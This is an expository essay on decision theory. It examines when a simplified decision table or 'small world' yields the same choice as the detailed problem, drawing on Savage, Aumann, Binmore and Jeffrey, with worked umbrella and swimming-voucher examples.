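# Simplified decision problems: when an abstract utility function can stand in for a real choice, and what it leaves out

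## What a decision problem keeps and what it discards

Decision theory studies how choices depend, or ought to depend, on what an agent believes and values. The economists, statisticians and philosophers who use it usually begin by replacing a real choice with a small table. The table lists the person's possible actions, the possible states of the world, and the result of each combination, with a number for how good each result is. The best action is then calculated from these numbers.

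Real choices are messier. A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella to work has a particular sky to judge, an umbrella with a bent rib, a laptop in her bag and a twenty-minute walk that could go in more ways than anyone could list. Her table will list only three results, under labels such as "wet" and "dry". Each label is a stand-in object, a simple item that takes the place of something complicated in the model. The "apple" and the "$100" of textbook examples are stand-in objects too. Once the table exists, the theory determines which option to choose. Whether that choice is any good for the commuter depends on how the table relates to her actual situation.

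### Acts, states and outcomes

The usual format for a decision problem goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. Acts are the options open to the agent. States are the features of the world that she cannot control and that help determine what happens to her. Outcomes are what an act leads to in a given state. She cares about outcomes for their own sake and about acts only for what they bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* adds the requirement that, in every possible situation, the agent performs exactly one act, exactly one state obtains and exactly one outcome follows.

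Here is the commuter's choice in that form, with probabilities at the head of the columns and utilities in brackets.

| | It rains (0.3) | It does not rain (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | dry, carrying (8) | dry, carrying (8) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (0) | dry, hands free (10) |

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, and on the most common reading it measures how confident the agent is. The commuter gives rain 0.3. A utility measures how much an outcome is worth to her. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each one weighted by the probability of its state:

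EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the states". Carrying the umbrella scores 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8. Leaving it scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. Under expected utility theory, she should choose the act with the highest score, so she should take the umbrella. If p is the probability of rain, leaving the umbrella scores 10 × (1 − p), which is more than 8 when p is below 0.2, so she should then leave it.

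The calculation uses the distances between the utilities as well as their order. If we lower "dry, carrying" from 8 to 6, the commuter still ranks the three outcomes as she did before, but carrying now scores 6 and not carrying scores 7, so the advice changes. Doubling every utility and adding 5 does not change the advice, because carrying then scores 21 and not carrying scores 19. The zero and the unit of the scale are free choices, as they are for temperature, but changing the relative sizes of the gaps can change the advice.

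### What a representation theorem shows

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard method for assigning a number like 8. The commuter compares the certainty of being dry with an umbrella in her hand with a lottery that leaves her either dry with free hands or wet. The chance of the better outcome rises until she is indifferent between the two options. If that happens at 80 per cent, "dry, carrying" is worth 8 on a scale from 0 (wet) to 10 (dry with free hands). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) applies the same procedure to holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff.

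The procedure assumes that she values a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on her preferences. First, she can compare any two lotteries. Second, if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Third, when she ranks three prospects, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Fourth, if she mixes the same third prospect, with the same chance, into two lotteries, her ranking of the two doesn't change. They proved that if her preferences meet these conditions, the outcomes can be given utilities such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

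A representation theorem shows that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if she were maximising expected utility. Savage proved one that derives both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey based his theory on one that assigns utilities to propositions.

The "as if" matters because a theorem of this kind does not by itself establish that the probabilities and utilities are really in the person's head. Several philosophers, including Lyle Zynda, have objected that the same preferences also fit a description in which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability and she does not maximise expected utility. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, contrasts two ways of reading the theory. On the naive reading, the agent starts with probabilities and utilities and works out what to prefer. On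 the orthodox reading, preferences come first and the probabilities and utilities are constructed mathematically from them, so if the commuter's preferences fail to match the calculation, she never had the probabilities and utilities used in it.

Both readings start from a list of outcomes, and no theorem of the von Neumann and Morgenstern type shows whether that list is sensible. Suppose the commuter's table had only two outcomes, "umbrella in hand" and "hands empty", and she preferred empty hands. Her preferences over lotteries between the two could easily meet all four conditions. The theorem would then give her utilities by which she should leave the umbrella at home in every weather. Her preferences would be consistent, but the table would leave out whether she gets wet.

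*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) does not start from a list of outcomes. It points out that people choose between instructions such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" or "if the broker recommends it, buy IBM, otherwise buy Google", which do not come with states and outcomes attached. Its theorem derives a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability and a utility function together from preferences over such instructions. This is attractive because the person who decides should be the one who constructs the table. But the instructions use a fixed stock of basic acts and yes-or-no questions about the world, so the description of the problem includes that stock from the start. If "will I get wet?" is not among the questions, and nothing else in the stock captures the same distinction, the derived table may omit it too.

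### Coarsening, and taking the labels on trust

People who write down a table like the commuter's usually simplify in two ways at once, and it pays to separate them.

One is coarsening, which merges several distinguishable states or outcomes into one. "Wet" is a coarse label. Suppose that on nine rainy walks out of ten the commuter would arrive with damp sleeves, which is worth 4 to her, and that on the tenth water would get into her bag and destroy the laptop, which is worth −36. The average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−36) = 0, the value in the table, so leaving the umbrella scores 7 whether or not she splits "wet" in two. Now suppose that she thinks only of damp sleeves when she reads "wet" and gives it a value of 4. Leaving the umbrella then scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2, so she goes out without it. Her mistake is in the value she gave "wet", since the label is as coarse as before.

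Everyone has to coarsen to some degree. Bradley's *Decision Problems* describes this as a trade between the quality of a decision and the effort of reaching it, since a person who tried to consider every feature of the world would run out of time and energy first. Bradley decides what to keep by sensitivity: a feature is relevant to the extent that changing its probability or utility changes the scores of the acts. Rain easily passes this test, unlike a dust storm on Mars. Bradley adds that the agent must be able to judge the feature, so weather columns in a decision table are of little use to someone who has no idea whether it will rain.

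A table that looks reasonable can easily fail the sensitivity test. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. Her table has two equally likely states, boat seaworthy or not. Life on the boat is worth 200 without storm damage and 20 with it, and staying at home is worth 100, so the boat has the higher expected utility, 110 to 100. A few pages later she calls the same table "hopelessly underspecified", because she also cares whether the money will last the year. The difference is only 10 points, so a modest chance of going broke at sea would make staying at home the better choice.

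The other simplification is to set aside correspondence, the relation between the items in a model and the things in the world they stand for, and assume that the labels refer to the right things. Suppose the commuter got back from a trip last night and her phone still shows the forecast for the city she left. The 0.3 is an excellent estimate of the chance of rain there, but the chance on her own street is 0.05, at which leaving the umbrella scores 9.5 and carrying it scores 8. She could divide "rain" into drizzle, showers and downpours, hour by hour, with a carefully judged utility for each, and every cell of the larger table would still be about the wrong city. This problem differs from a poor forecast for her own street, which would at least be about the right place.

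Outcomes can be wrong in the same way. If the umbrella by the door has a torn canopy, the cell where she carries it through the rain should read something like "wet, carrying", worth perhaps −1, instead of "dry, carrying". Carrying then scores 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 8 = 5.3, which is less than the alternative's 7.

This second case is partly coarsening again, since two more columns, for a torn and an intact canopy, would address it, and adding columns is often a sensible repair. But the new columns need labels, and "canopy intact" has to refer to the umbrella she is about to pick up, not the one she remembers buying. No further column can guarantee that, so at some point somebody has to open the umbrella and look.

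A table also needs one definite outcome in every cell and a complete list of states. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, examines what happens when an agent cannot supply them. If the commuter suspects her umbrella is torn but cannot say what would happen to her in the rain, she faces what Drechsler calls option uncertainty. If she has never considered that a gust could turn the umbrella inside out, she faces state space uncertainty. Drechsler notes the convention of reading a table of Savage's kind as containing everything relevant to the decision. This convention hides both gaps, because a table with a missing column still looks complete.

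### The analyst's model and the agent's model

So far the commuter has filled in her own table, but often someone else does it for her. Thoma notes that an agent may use decision theory to decide what to do, and a third party may use it to predict her behaviour, to understand it, or to judge whether it was rational. A model can suit one of these uses and not another, since a person can act rationally by the standard of expected utility without calculating anything, and if she is bad at such calculations a rule of thumb may serve her better. An analyst's model describes someone's choice, while the agent's own model is the one she uses to choose, and it is part of the wider world model with which she predicts what her acts will do.

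An omission that is harmless when predicting someone's choice can be ruinous when making the choice. Suppose an umbrella seller has watched the commuter for a year and noticed that she carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. He chooses the utilities 10, 8 and 0 because they fit her behaviour. He doesn't know about the laptop, but his predictions are no less accurate, because he inferred the 0 for "wet" from her choices, which already reflect her worry about the laptop. But if the commuter forgets the laptop when she fills in her own table, she writes 4 for "wet" and goes out without an umbrella.

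The harm can also go the other way. One morning she leaves the laptop at the office. She knows her bag is empty, so "wet" now means only damp sleeves and is worth 4. At a 0.3 chance of rain, she leaves the umbrella behind. After a year of correct predictions, the seller still expects her to carry it.

Analyst and agent can also differ over whether two descriptions refer to the same event. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment by McNeil and others (1982) in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 were alive after the operation, 68 after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the corresponding numbers were 100, 77 and 22. Another group read the same figures as deaths. Radiation was the choice of 18 per cent of those who read about survival and 44 per cent of those who read about deaths. Because the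 groups were separate, we can't tell how many individuals would have switched, but it is hard to explain a gap of 26 percentage points by anything except the wording.

An analyst would draw up one table for both groups, since "90 live" and "10 die" describe the same event. The two descriptions are equally detailed, so no information is lost through coarsening. In the formal language of Blume and colleagues, the two sentences are separate until the agent adopts an explicit assumption that links them. An agent who has not adopted it can treat them differently without violating any of the axioms. *Language-based Decisions* (2021), a later paper that develops the approach, attributes framing effects in general to this kind of mismatch between how the modeller and the agent conceive of the world.

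Anyone using a table like the commuter's to make or predict a choice therefore needs to know whether the simplified problem gives the same choice as the detailed one would, and whether it is about the same things.

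## Savage's small worlds and the probabilities they yield

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics* (first edition 1954), asks when a simplified decision problem gives the same choice as the detailed one behind it. He admits that he has no complete answer, but he does find a precise condition. He also finds that a simplified problem can violate this condition even when every choice within the problem looks sound.

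Savage begins with two conflicting proverbs. "Look before you leap" means surveying what might happen and deciding now what to do in each case. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving later problems until later. Savage builds his theory on the first. An act, for him, can be a whole plan with an instruction for every contingency, so that a chain of decisions becomes one decision. In his best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If he doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the problem has four states instead of two. If he would have to decide what else to eat after spoiling the omelette, "break into bowl" has to become several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

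Repairs of this kind enlarge the table, and the method has no rule for when the cook should stop. At the limit is the grand world, in which a person decides once and for all how to live, considering every course that events might take. Savage treats this as the idealisation behind his whole argument, but he is clear that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead confine their attention to a small world, a problem narrow enough to survey. Savage could give no rules for choosing one and thought the choice a matter of judgement and experience, on which people agree fairly well in practice. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with “Small Worlds”* later built that judgement into a formal model, in which the decision maker constructs a new set of states for each situation from the events that seem relevant to the act she is considering.

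### Outcomes as gambles

A small world comes from coarsening a larger one, which means ignoring some distinctions between states without leaving any states out. Savage compares the world of a dozen eggs with the world of the one brown egg among them. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the smaller world but a set of 2,048 states in the larger one, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs.

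The outcomes change more drastically, because Savage defines a small-world outcome as a grand-world act, something that itself has different results in different grand-world states. In his example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money and go without a car. The simplest analysis treats these as three sure enjoyments, though how each turns out depends on events it leaves out. The convertible will make up for its fragility only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for, somewhere warm and scenic. Either car will be a mistake if someone in the family falls ill and he needs the cash, and if prices are about to soar, almost any durable purchase is better than money in the bank. "The convertible" therefore stands in for a gamble over all these possibilities. Even "nothing", the result of a losing lottery ticket, is a gamble in this sense.

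A coarse label causes a problem when it stands for different gambles in different states. Drechsler uses a refined version of the omelette example, taken from the statistician Glenn Shafer, in which a guest can tell whether eggs are less than 36 hours old. "Five-egg omelette" now covers both a fresh omelette and a stale one. Suppose the cook thinks that a rotten sixth egg makes it more likely that the other five are stale. A five-egg omelette is then a worse prospect if the sixth egg is rotten than if it is good, but a table with only the coarse label cannot show this difference.

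### The condition for a sound small world

To see when this matters, write V(x | B) for the expected grand-world utility of outcome x, given that the small-world state B obtains. Write U(x) for its expected utility overall, which is the average of V(x | B) across the states, weighted by their probabilities P(B). If an act leads to outcome x(B) in state B, its true score, by the standard of the grand world, is

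Σ P(B) × V(x(B) | B)

Someone who works inside the small world has only one number for each outcome, so she calculates

Σ P(B) × U(x(B))

The two scores agree if V(x | B) = U(x) for every outcome x and every state B. The assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state is called state-independent utility.

It is slightly more than Savage needs. If rain makes a person gloomy and takes 5 points off every outcome alike, every act loses the same amount on average, and their ranking stays as it was. So he puts the condition on differences between outcomes:

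V(x | B) − V(y | B) = U(x) − U(y)

This condition must hold for every pair of outcomes x and y and every state B with probability above zero. A small world that meets it and satisfies Savage's seven postulates is a microcosm.

Now suppose that the states stretch or shrink the differences. In state B, every gap between two outcomes is a(B) times its overall size:

V(x | B) − V(y | B) = a(B) × [U(x) − U(y)]

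The factor can vary from state to state, but within a state it is common to all the outcomes. Take one outcome y, such as winning nothing, as a fixed reference. The true score of an act then splits into two sums:

Σ P(B) × V(y | B) + Σ P(B) × a(B) × [U(x(B)) − U(y)]

The first sum is the same for every act and cannot affect a choice. The second ranks the acts exactly as an expected utility calculation would if the probability of each state were

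Q(B) = P(B) × a(B)

These numbers add up to 1 because U is the average of V across the states, which makes the factors average 1. None of the numbers is negative as long as no state reverses the ranking of the outcomes. Q then meets the formal definition of a probability, but it equals P only if the factor is 1 in every state.

Savage calls any small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm, whether or not its probabilities are right. Three of the seven postulates carry over automatically from the grand world, including the requirement that the person can put all acts in a consistent order. The other four restrict how someone may divide up the grand world, and two of these matter here. One requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the state. The other requires that a person who would rather bet on one event than on another does so whatever the prize. A factor common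 to all the outcomes satisfies both. Savage was surprised that U is a correct utility function for every pseudo-microcosm, so that only the probabilities can be wrong.

In Savage's own abstract example, the grand world is a square, each vertical line through it is a small-world state, and the outcomes are zero and some multiples of a single positive function on the square. If the function's average along a line is high, every prize is worth more there, so the probability inferred for that line is too high.

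### The swimming voucher

The same thing can happen with two states and one prize. A swimmer thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow. Someone offers her bets for a voucher to an open-air pool, valid only tomorrow. The voucher is worth 1 to her if it rains and 3 if it is dry, and winning nothing is worth 0 either way.

| | It rains (0.5) | It is dry (0.5) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
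| Voucher if it rains | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Voucher if it is dry | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Voucher in any weather | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An analyst who sees only her choices wants to know how probable she thinks dry weather is. He brings a spinner whose pointer can stop anywhere on a dial, and offers her a voucher if it stops in a marked part. The spinner has no connection with the weather, so if the marked part is a fraction r of the dial, the bet is worth 2 × r to her. She is indifferent between this bet and the one on dry weather when 2 × r = 1.5, or r = 0.75, so the analyst concludes that she gives dry weather a probability of 0.75. The formula gives the same answer. A voucher is worth 2 overall, so the factor is 3/2 in dry weather and 1/2 in rain, and 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. The spinner also supplies the finely divisible events that one of the postulates requires.

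The analyst cannot correct his mistake by offering the swimmer more bets for vouchers. Compare her with a man who really does give dry weather a probability of 0.75, and to whom a voucher is worth 2 in any weather. A bet's score is the probability of the weather multiplied by the worth of the prize in that weather. For him, a voucher if it is dry scores 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and a voucher if it rains scores 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The swimmer's scores are the same, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the two of them will value any combination of weather and dial equally. Since they make the same choices, hers cannot be inconsistent with one another if his are not.

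A prize with a different factor would expose the problem. Suppose the analyst adds a cash prize worth 0.5 to the swimmer in either weather. She still ranks the voucher above the cash and the cash above nothing, whether it rains or not. But she prefers a bet on dry weather to a bet on rain when the prize is a voucher, and is indifferent between them when the prize is cash. This breaks the postulate that the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on, so the enlarged small world isn't even a pseudo-microcosm. The analyst now knows that the value of some prize varies with the weather, but not which one, because her choices would also fit someone who gives dry weather a probability of 0.75, values the voucher equally in any weather, and finds cash three times as useful in the rain.

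The false 0.75 predicts bets on vouchers perfectly, but it can do harm when the analyst uses it for other decisions. Suppose he advises the swimmer on a ticket that costs 6 euros and pays 10 if it is dry, and that sums this small are worth the same to her in either weather. At 0.75 the ticket returns 7.50 euros on average, so he tells her to buy it, but at 0.5 it returns only 5 and she would overpay.

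The error can also run in the other direction, when the swimmer fills in the table herself. She takes the correct probability of 0.5 from a good forecast and enters the voucher's average value, 2, in both columns. She must then choose between a bet that gives her one voucher if it is dry and a bet that gives her two if it rains. The second voucher is for a friend and is worth as much to her as the first. Her table gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the bet on dry weather and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the bet on rain, so she bets on rain. The true scores are 1.5 and 1, so she chooses wrongly even though her probability and her average are both correct. Partition invariance, the property of decision rules whose recommendations stay the same when outcomes are merged, would help only if each cell had its own correct average, 3 for a dry swim and 1 for a wet one.

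Both of them go wrong because the small world leaves out a correlation between the weather and the value of the prize. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) points out that Savage's axioms justify maximising expected utility when the model contains every uncertainty, but that this justification does not automatically extend to small worlds. *Uncertainty from the Small to the Large* (2021) considers correlations between small worlds. In its model, an analyst watches someone make two separate kinds of bet but never sees a bet that depends on both. He can recover her beliefs about each small world and her utilities for pairs of prizes, but her view of how the two worlds are connected is harder to determine.

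### Constant acts and the Aumann letter

The natural fix is to offer prizes whose value does not vary with the state, and money is the usual candidate. Savage shows that two such prizes would be enough. If the difference in value between them is the same in every state, the postulates imply that the difference between any other two outcomes is also constant across states.

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) gives an example in which a man's bets misrepresent his beliefs. Aumann, a game theorist, imagines a man who loves his wife and is waiting for her to undergo a dangerous operation. The man thinks her chances of survival are even, but he may still prefer a 100-dollar bet on her survival to the same bet on a coin toss, because the money will mean very little to him if she dies. An analyst who inferred his beliefs from that preference would think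 he was more hopeful than he is. The letter was published in 1987 in a volume by the economist Jacques Drèze.

Savage conceded in his reply that the difficulty was serious, but he was willing to accept it. His book had described outcomes as states of the person, and he thought the framework could cover cases like this one if people accepted some strange language. He could even contemplate the wife dying, in the medical sense, and yet being returned to her husband in good health.

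Savage's theory requires a person to rank constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. It also counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act, whether or not anyone could perform it. In the omelette problem, one bizarre-sounding constant act produces a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. The philosophers Gaifman and Liu object that Savage's proofs need problematic assumptions beyond his postulates, including the supply of constant acts.

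The swimmer's case shows how hard it is to have both constant acts and constant values. If the outcome is "a voucher", she can easily imagine winning it in any weather, but its value depends on the weather. If the outcomes are "a swim in the sun" and "a swim in the rain", their values are fixed at 3 and 1, but a constant act would then have to give her a swim in the sun even when it rains.

*State-dependent utility and decision theory*, a survey of attempts to do without the assumption, confirms that the analyst's problem is general. If the agent cannot influence which state occurs and her utilities may depend on it, her observable choices do not determine her probabilities. The survey suggests using hypothetical preferences. The analyst could ask the husband how he would bet if he knew that winning would mean as much to him either way. Even if his answer were sincere, the analyst would be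 relying on what he said about an imaginary choice, whereas the method was attractive because it relied on what people do.

The naive and orthodox readings of decision theory differ on what makes 0.5 the swimmer's true probability. On the naive reading, it is how confident she is. On the orthodox reading, which treats preferences as fundamental, the 0.5 has to come from her preferences over grand-world acts. The 0.75 is then wrong only by comparison with preferences that neither she nor the analyst could write down.

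Savage saw the problem and thought it impossible to verify his condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Shafer went further and, as Drechsler reports, called the grand world an outrageous fiction. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer treats an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy with a gambler's problem in a game of pure chance. Savage nonetheless felt there was little danger of being misled by a false microcosm. His best evidence is a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the prizes, so Jones can expect the same from a convertible whichever ticket wins it. Formally, the draw is statistically independent of the gambles that serve as prizes, which is enough to guarantee the condition. The two would not be independent if Jones won the convertible on condition that he got his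 holiday. Illness and unemployment also change what money is worth to people, so Savage's confidence is hard to share for these events, whose probabilities an insurer would very much like to know.

The philosopher James Joyce, in his 1999 book on causal decision theory, proposes a requirement that a person can meet without solving the grand-world problem. If she acts on a small-world preference, she commits herself to the view that she would keep it after thinking the matter through in full detail. If she has reason to expect that she would change her mind, that is a reason not to rely on the preference. The swimmer who entered 2 in both columns has reason to expect this once she remembers how little she likes swimming in the rain.

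### Is the theory valid only in small worlds?

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) argues that Savage's theory holds only in small worlds. He compares those who treat it as the one rational way to make any decision to people who do geometry as though the earth were flat. The angles of a triangle in a field add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as any ancient Greek could have measured, but across a large part of the globe they can add up to much more, and Euclid's axioms fail.

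His main reason is that the axioms test whether a person's decisions are consistent with one another, not whether her beliefs are accurate. A gambler who feels lucky can bet on roulette with perfect consistency, and her bets may still imply probabilities that differ from the wheel's frequencies. Consistency also should not always take priority. Quantum theory and relativity are inconsistent where they overlap, but physicists knowingly keep both because each predicts so accurately in its own domain.

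Consistency mattered to Savage, on Binmore's account, as a way of improving gut feelings. A person asks herself what she would believe after each piece of news that might reach her, finds that some of the answers clash, and revises them until they fit. Savage did something similar in Paris, when he learned that his answers to a puzzle of the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent and changed them. The procedure requires her to go through all the possible news beforehand, which she can do only if her world is small enough. In a large world, something will happen whose implications she never worked out, as happened to many people in the credit crunch of 2007–2008. Binmore thinks that she would then be foolish merely to update her old probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of new evidence. She should think again, and she may end up anywhere. (Possibilities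 that she had never conceived of raise the further problem of awareness growth.)

The voucher example supports Binmore on accuracy, because the swimmer's bets pass every test of consistency but imply a probability of 0.75 for an event she considers 0.5 likely. It also counts against where he draws the boundary, because her world is about as small as a world can be and the analyst can survey all of it. Binmore could answer that her world is not properly small because it omits something that matters, the effect of rain on a swim. But then "small" would mean "adequate", and we could not judge whether a world was small from its size.

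Binmore also cites Savage in support, writing that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. He had earlier written, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, that Savage used much the same words to reject the idea that all worlds can be treated as small. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, likewise apply "utterly ridiculous" to the attempt to put large-world problems into the theory's terms, and cite page 16 as the source.

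On that page, Savage is instead calling it utterly ridiculous to demand that a person envisage every conceivable policy for the rest of his life, in its smallest details, and decide on one here and now, because he thinks the task is far beyond human powers. He uses "preposterous" in the next paragraph, to describe the principle of looking before one leaps "if carried to extremes". In the same sentence, he defends that principle as the proper subject of the book.

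Savage's defence is that crossing bridges when one comes to them *means* marking off a world small enough that one can look before leaping in it. The two proverbs therefore don't divide problems into those that suit the theory and those that don't, as *Making decisions in large worlds* supposes. Drechsler's reading is closer to the text. She thinks Savage would model a big question, such as how much public money to spend on climate change over twenty years, only as far as the available information allows. Savage's own worry is also the opposite of Binmore's. He assumes that the theory holds, as an idealisation, for the grand decision, and asks whether it still holds in a small world. He even remarks that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. He objects to one all-embracing world because it is vague and because a modest one is simpler to work with.

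Binmore is still right that every practical use of the theory relies on small worlds. Savage bases his book's claim to realism on the idea that some isolated decisions reproduce the grand decision in miniature. The point about accuracy holds whether or not Savage would have agreed with it.

One candidate for a better theory of large worlds is Conviction Narrative Theory, a psychological account on which people facing deep uncertainty choose by using stories that feel right to them. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, argues that its proponents apply a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems but praise their own for how it handles small-world ones. Greco argues that if we hold both to the same standard, it is much less clear which is better.

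The reply also has some force against Binmore, although Greco's target is a different theory. Someone who chooses by telling herself a story has to leave nearly everything out of it, just as the commuter does with her table. Binmore says that a person in a large world must decide which possibilities to think through, and that nobody has a formal model of how she should do it. So the need to pick a small world is no reason to prefer a rival to expected utility theory. The false 0.75 is a separate problem, because it comes from inferring probabilities from bets and cannot arise in a theory that never does so.

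## When merging outcomes leaves the choice unchanged

Savage's formula gives each outcome a single number, which stays the same in every state. Richard Jeffrey dropped that restriction. In his theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and each proposition has a probability and a utility, which Jeffrey called its desirability. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's axioms. The cell where the commuter carries her umbrella through the rain becomes the proposition "I carry the umbrella and it rains", and its utility can differ from that of the cell where she carries it on a dry day.

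### Jeffrey's averaging rule

Suppose that A₁ and A₂ cannot both be true. Jeffrey's rule for the desirability of "A₁ or A₂" is

U(A₁ or A₂) = [P(A₁) × U(A₁) + P(A₂) × U(A₂)] / [P(A₁) + P(A₂)]

When two propositions can't both be true, the desirability of their disjunction is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains this with Savage's example of an outcome, "a refreshing swim with friends". The swimmer may get cramp, so the value of the swim is an average over swims with and without cramp. A swimmer with cramp may drown, so the value of a swim with cramp is also an average. Under Bolker's axioms, every proposition divides into more specific ones, so there is no final outcome whose value is independent of what the person believes.

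The rule also avoids the impossible acts that Savage needed, such as Broome's example of a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. Nobody has to rank such acts, because combining propositions leaves their probabilities unchanged.

Merging is harmless under Jeffrey's rule. Write P(E | A) for the probability of state E given that the agent does A. If the states E₁, E₂ and so on exclude one another and cover every possibility, the rule gives

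U(A) = Σ P(Eᵢ | A) × U(A and Eᵢ)

When we merge E₁ and E₂, the merged state has probability P(E₁ | A) + P(E₂ | A), and the value of its cell is an average with that sum as its denominator. Multiplying the probability by the value cancels the sum and leaves P(E₁ | A) × U(A and E₁) + P(E₂ | A) × U(A and E₂), which is what the separate cells contributed. So no act's score changes, however many states we merge.

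The commuter can try this on her own table. Suppose half of all rainy days are windy, and the wind turns her umbrella inside out, leaving her as wet as if she had none.

| | Rain, calm (0.15) | Rain, windy (0.15) | No rain (0.7) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 8 | 0 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Carrying scored 8 in the original table and beat leaving. Now it scores 6.8 and loses. The advice changes because the original table was wrong to give "carrying in rain" an 8, which she chose while picturing an umbrella that works, and not because the new table has an extra column. If she merges the two kinds of rain again and gives that cell its average, 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, carrying still scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8.

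Partition invariance therefore helps only someone who already knows the average. Experience can sometimes supply that average, so using the merged table doesn't always require drawing up the detailed one first. A commuter who has walked to work in the rain for years may have a fair idea of how well those walks went on average when she had an umbrella, even if she never noticed that the bad ones were windy. She can write down something close to 4 and get the right answer from a table that leaves out wind. If she moves to the coast, where rainy days are windier, she will need a new estimate.

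The average must also be calculated separately for each act, because a detail left out of the table can affect one act and not another. Wind, for example, halves the value of carrying an umbrella in the rain but makes no difference to leaving it at home. Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) gives an example in which values depend on the state and probabilities depend on the act. Someone is deciding whether to buy health insurance, and her table lists her income in good and in poor health. Income may be worth more to her when she is ill, because she needs to pay for help, or less, because she enjoys it less. Once insured, she may also take less care of her health. Savage's theory would require her to redescribe the outcomes and states until neither dependence remained. Jeffrey's theory lets her keep the table and assign a suitable probability and value to each cell. Bradley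 calls a theory "representation tolerant" if people can apply it to a problem in whichever form they find useful, and he prefers Jeffrey's framework to Savage's largely for this reason.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, goes further, holding that every reasonable theory of choice must be partition invariant because nobody ever faces a decision in full detail. He finds that Savage's formula and the usual formula of causal decision theory, which he supports, both lack this property. Causal decision theorists object that Jeffrey's P(E | A) measures how far an act is evidence for a state, when what matters is how far the act would bring the state about. (Someone carrying an umbrella may be good evidence of rain but doesn't cause it.) Joyce keeps Jeffrey's averaging rule inside each cell but uses causal probabilities in it. The two camps then agree about how to merge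 outcomes and disagree only about which probabilities to use as weights.

Jeffrey's theory has a drawback, which is that almost any set of preferences fits more than one probability. The swimmer's bets also fitted two, but that was because her small world was a pseudo-microcosm. Suppose a woman thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, values rain at −1 and dry weather at 1, and considers nothing worth less than −1.5. By a theorem of Bolker's, her preferences among propositions also fit a probability of 0.75 for dry weather, with rain worth −3 and dry weather still worth 1, as long as her other probabilities and values change to match. The average over all weather is 0 on both descriptions. Joyce does not think this counts against the theory. He would apply the laws of probability directly to people's beliefs instead of deriving them from preferences. This works for a commuter who fills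 in her own table, because she can consult her beliefs, but an analyst who knows only her choices is worse off with Jeffrey's theory than with Savage's.

### How accurate the averages need to be

The commuter will rarely know an average exactly. Suppose she knows only that every value in her coarse table is within e of the true average for that act and that merged state. An act's score is a weighted average of its cells, and the weights add up to 1, so if no cell is out by more than e, the score is not out by more than e either. The worst case for a comparison between acts a and b is that she overrates a by e and underrates b by e. Hence

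true lead of a over b ≥ lead of a over b in the coarse table − 2e

If a leads by more than 2e in the coarse table, it is truly better. If it leads by less, she may choose the wrong act by following the table, but she loses at most 2e, because the act she chose scored at least as high as the other in the table.

In the original umbrella table, carrying the umbrella scored 8 and not carrying it scored 7, so the recommendation to carry it was sure to be right if every cell was off by less than 0.5. But the 8 for carrying an umbrella in the rain was off by 4.

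The 2e rule is cautious because it gives errors in unlikely states the same weight as errors in likely ones. The commuter can do better by weighting each error by the probability of its state. Rain has a probability of 0.3, so an error of 4 in that column moves the score by 1.2, which is enough to overturn a lead of 1. An error below 1/0.3, or about 3.3, would not overturn it. The error stays below this limit if the umbrella fails on fewer than five rainy days in twelve. The commuter therefore only needs to know whether it is windy on more or fewer than five rainy days in twelve, which many people could judge without knowing the exact frequency.

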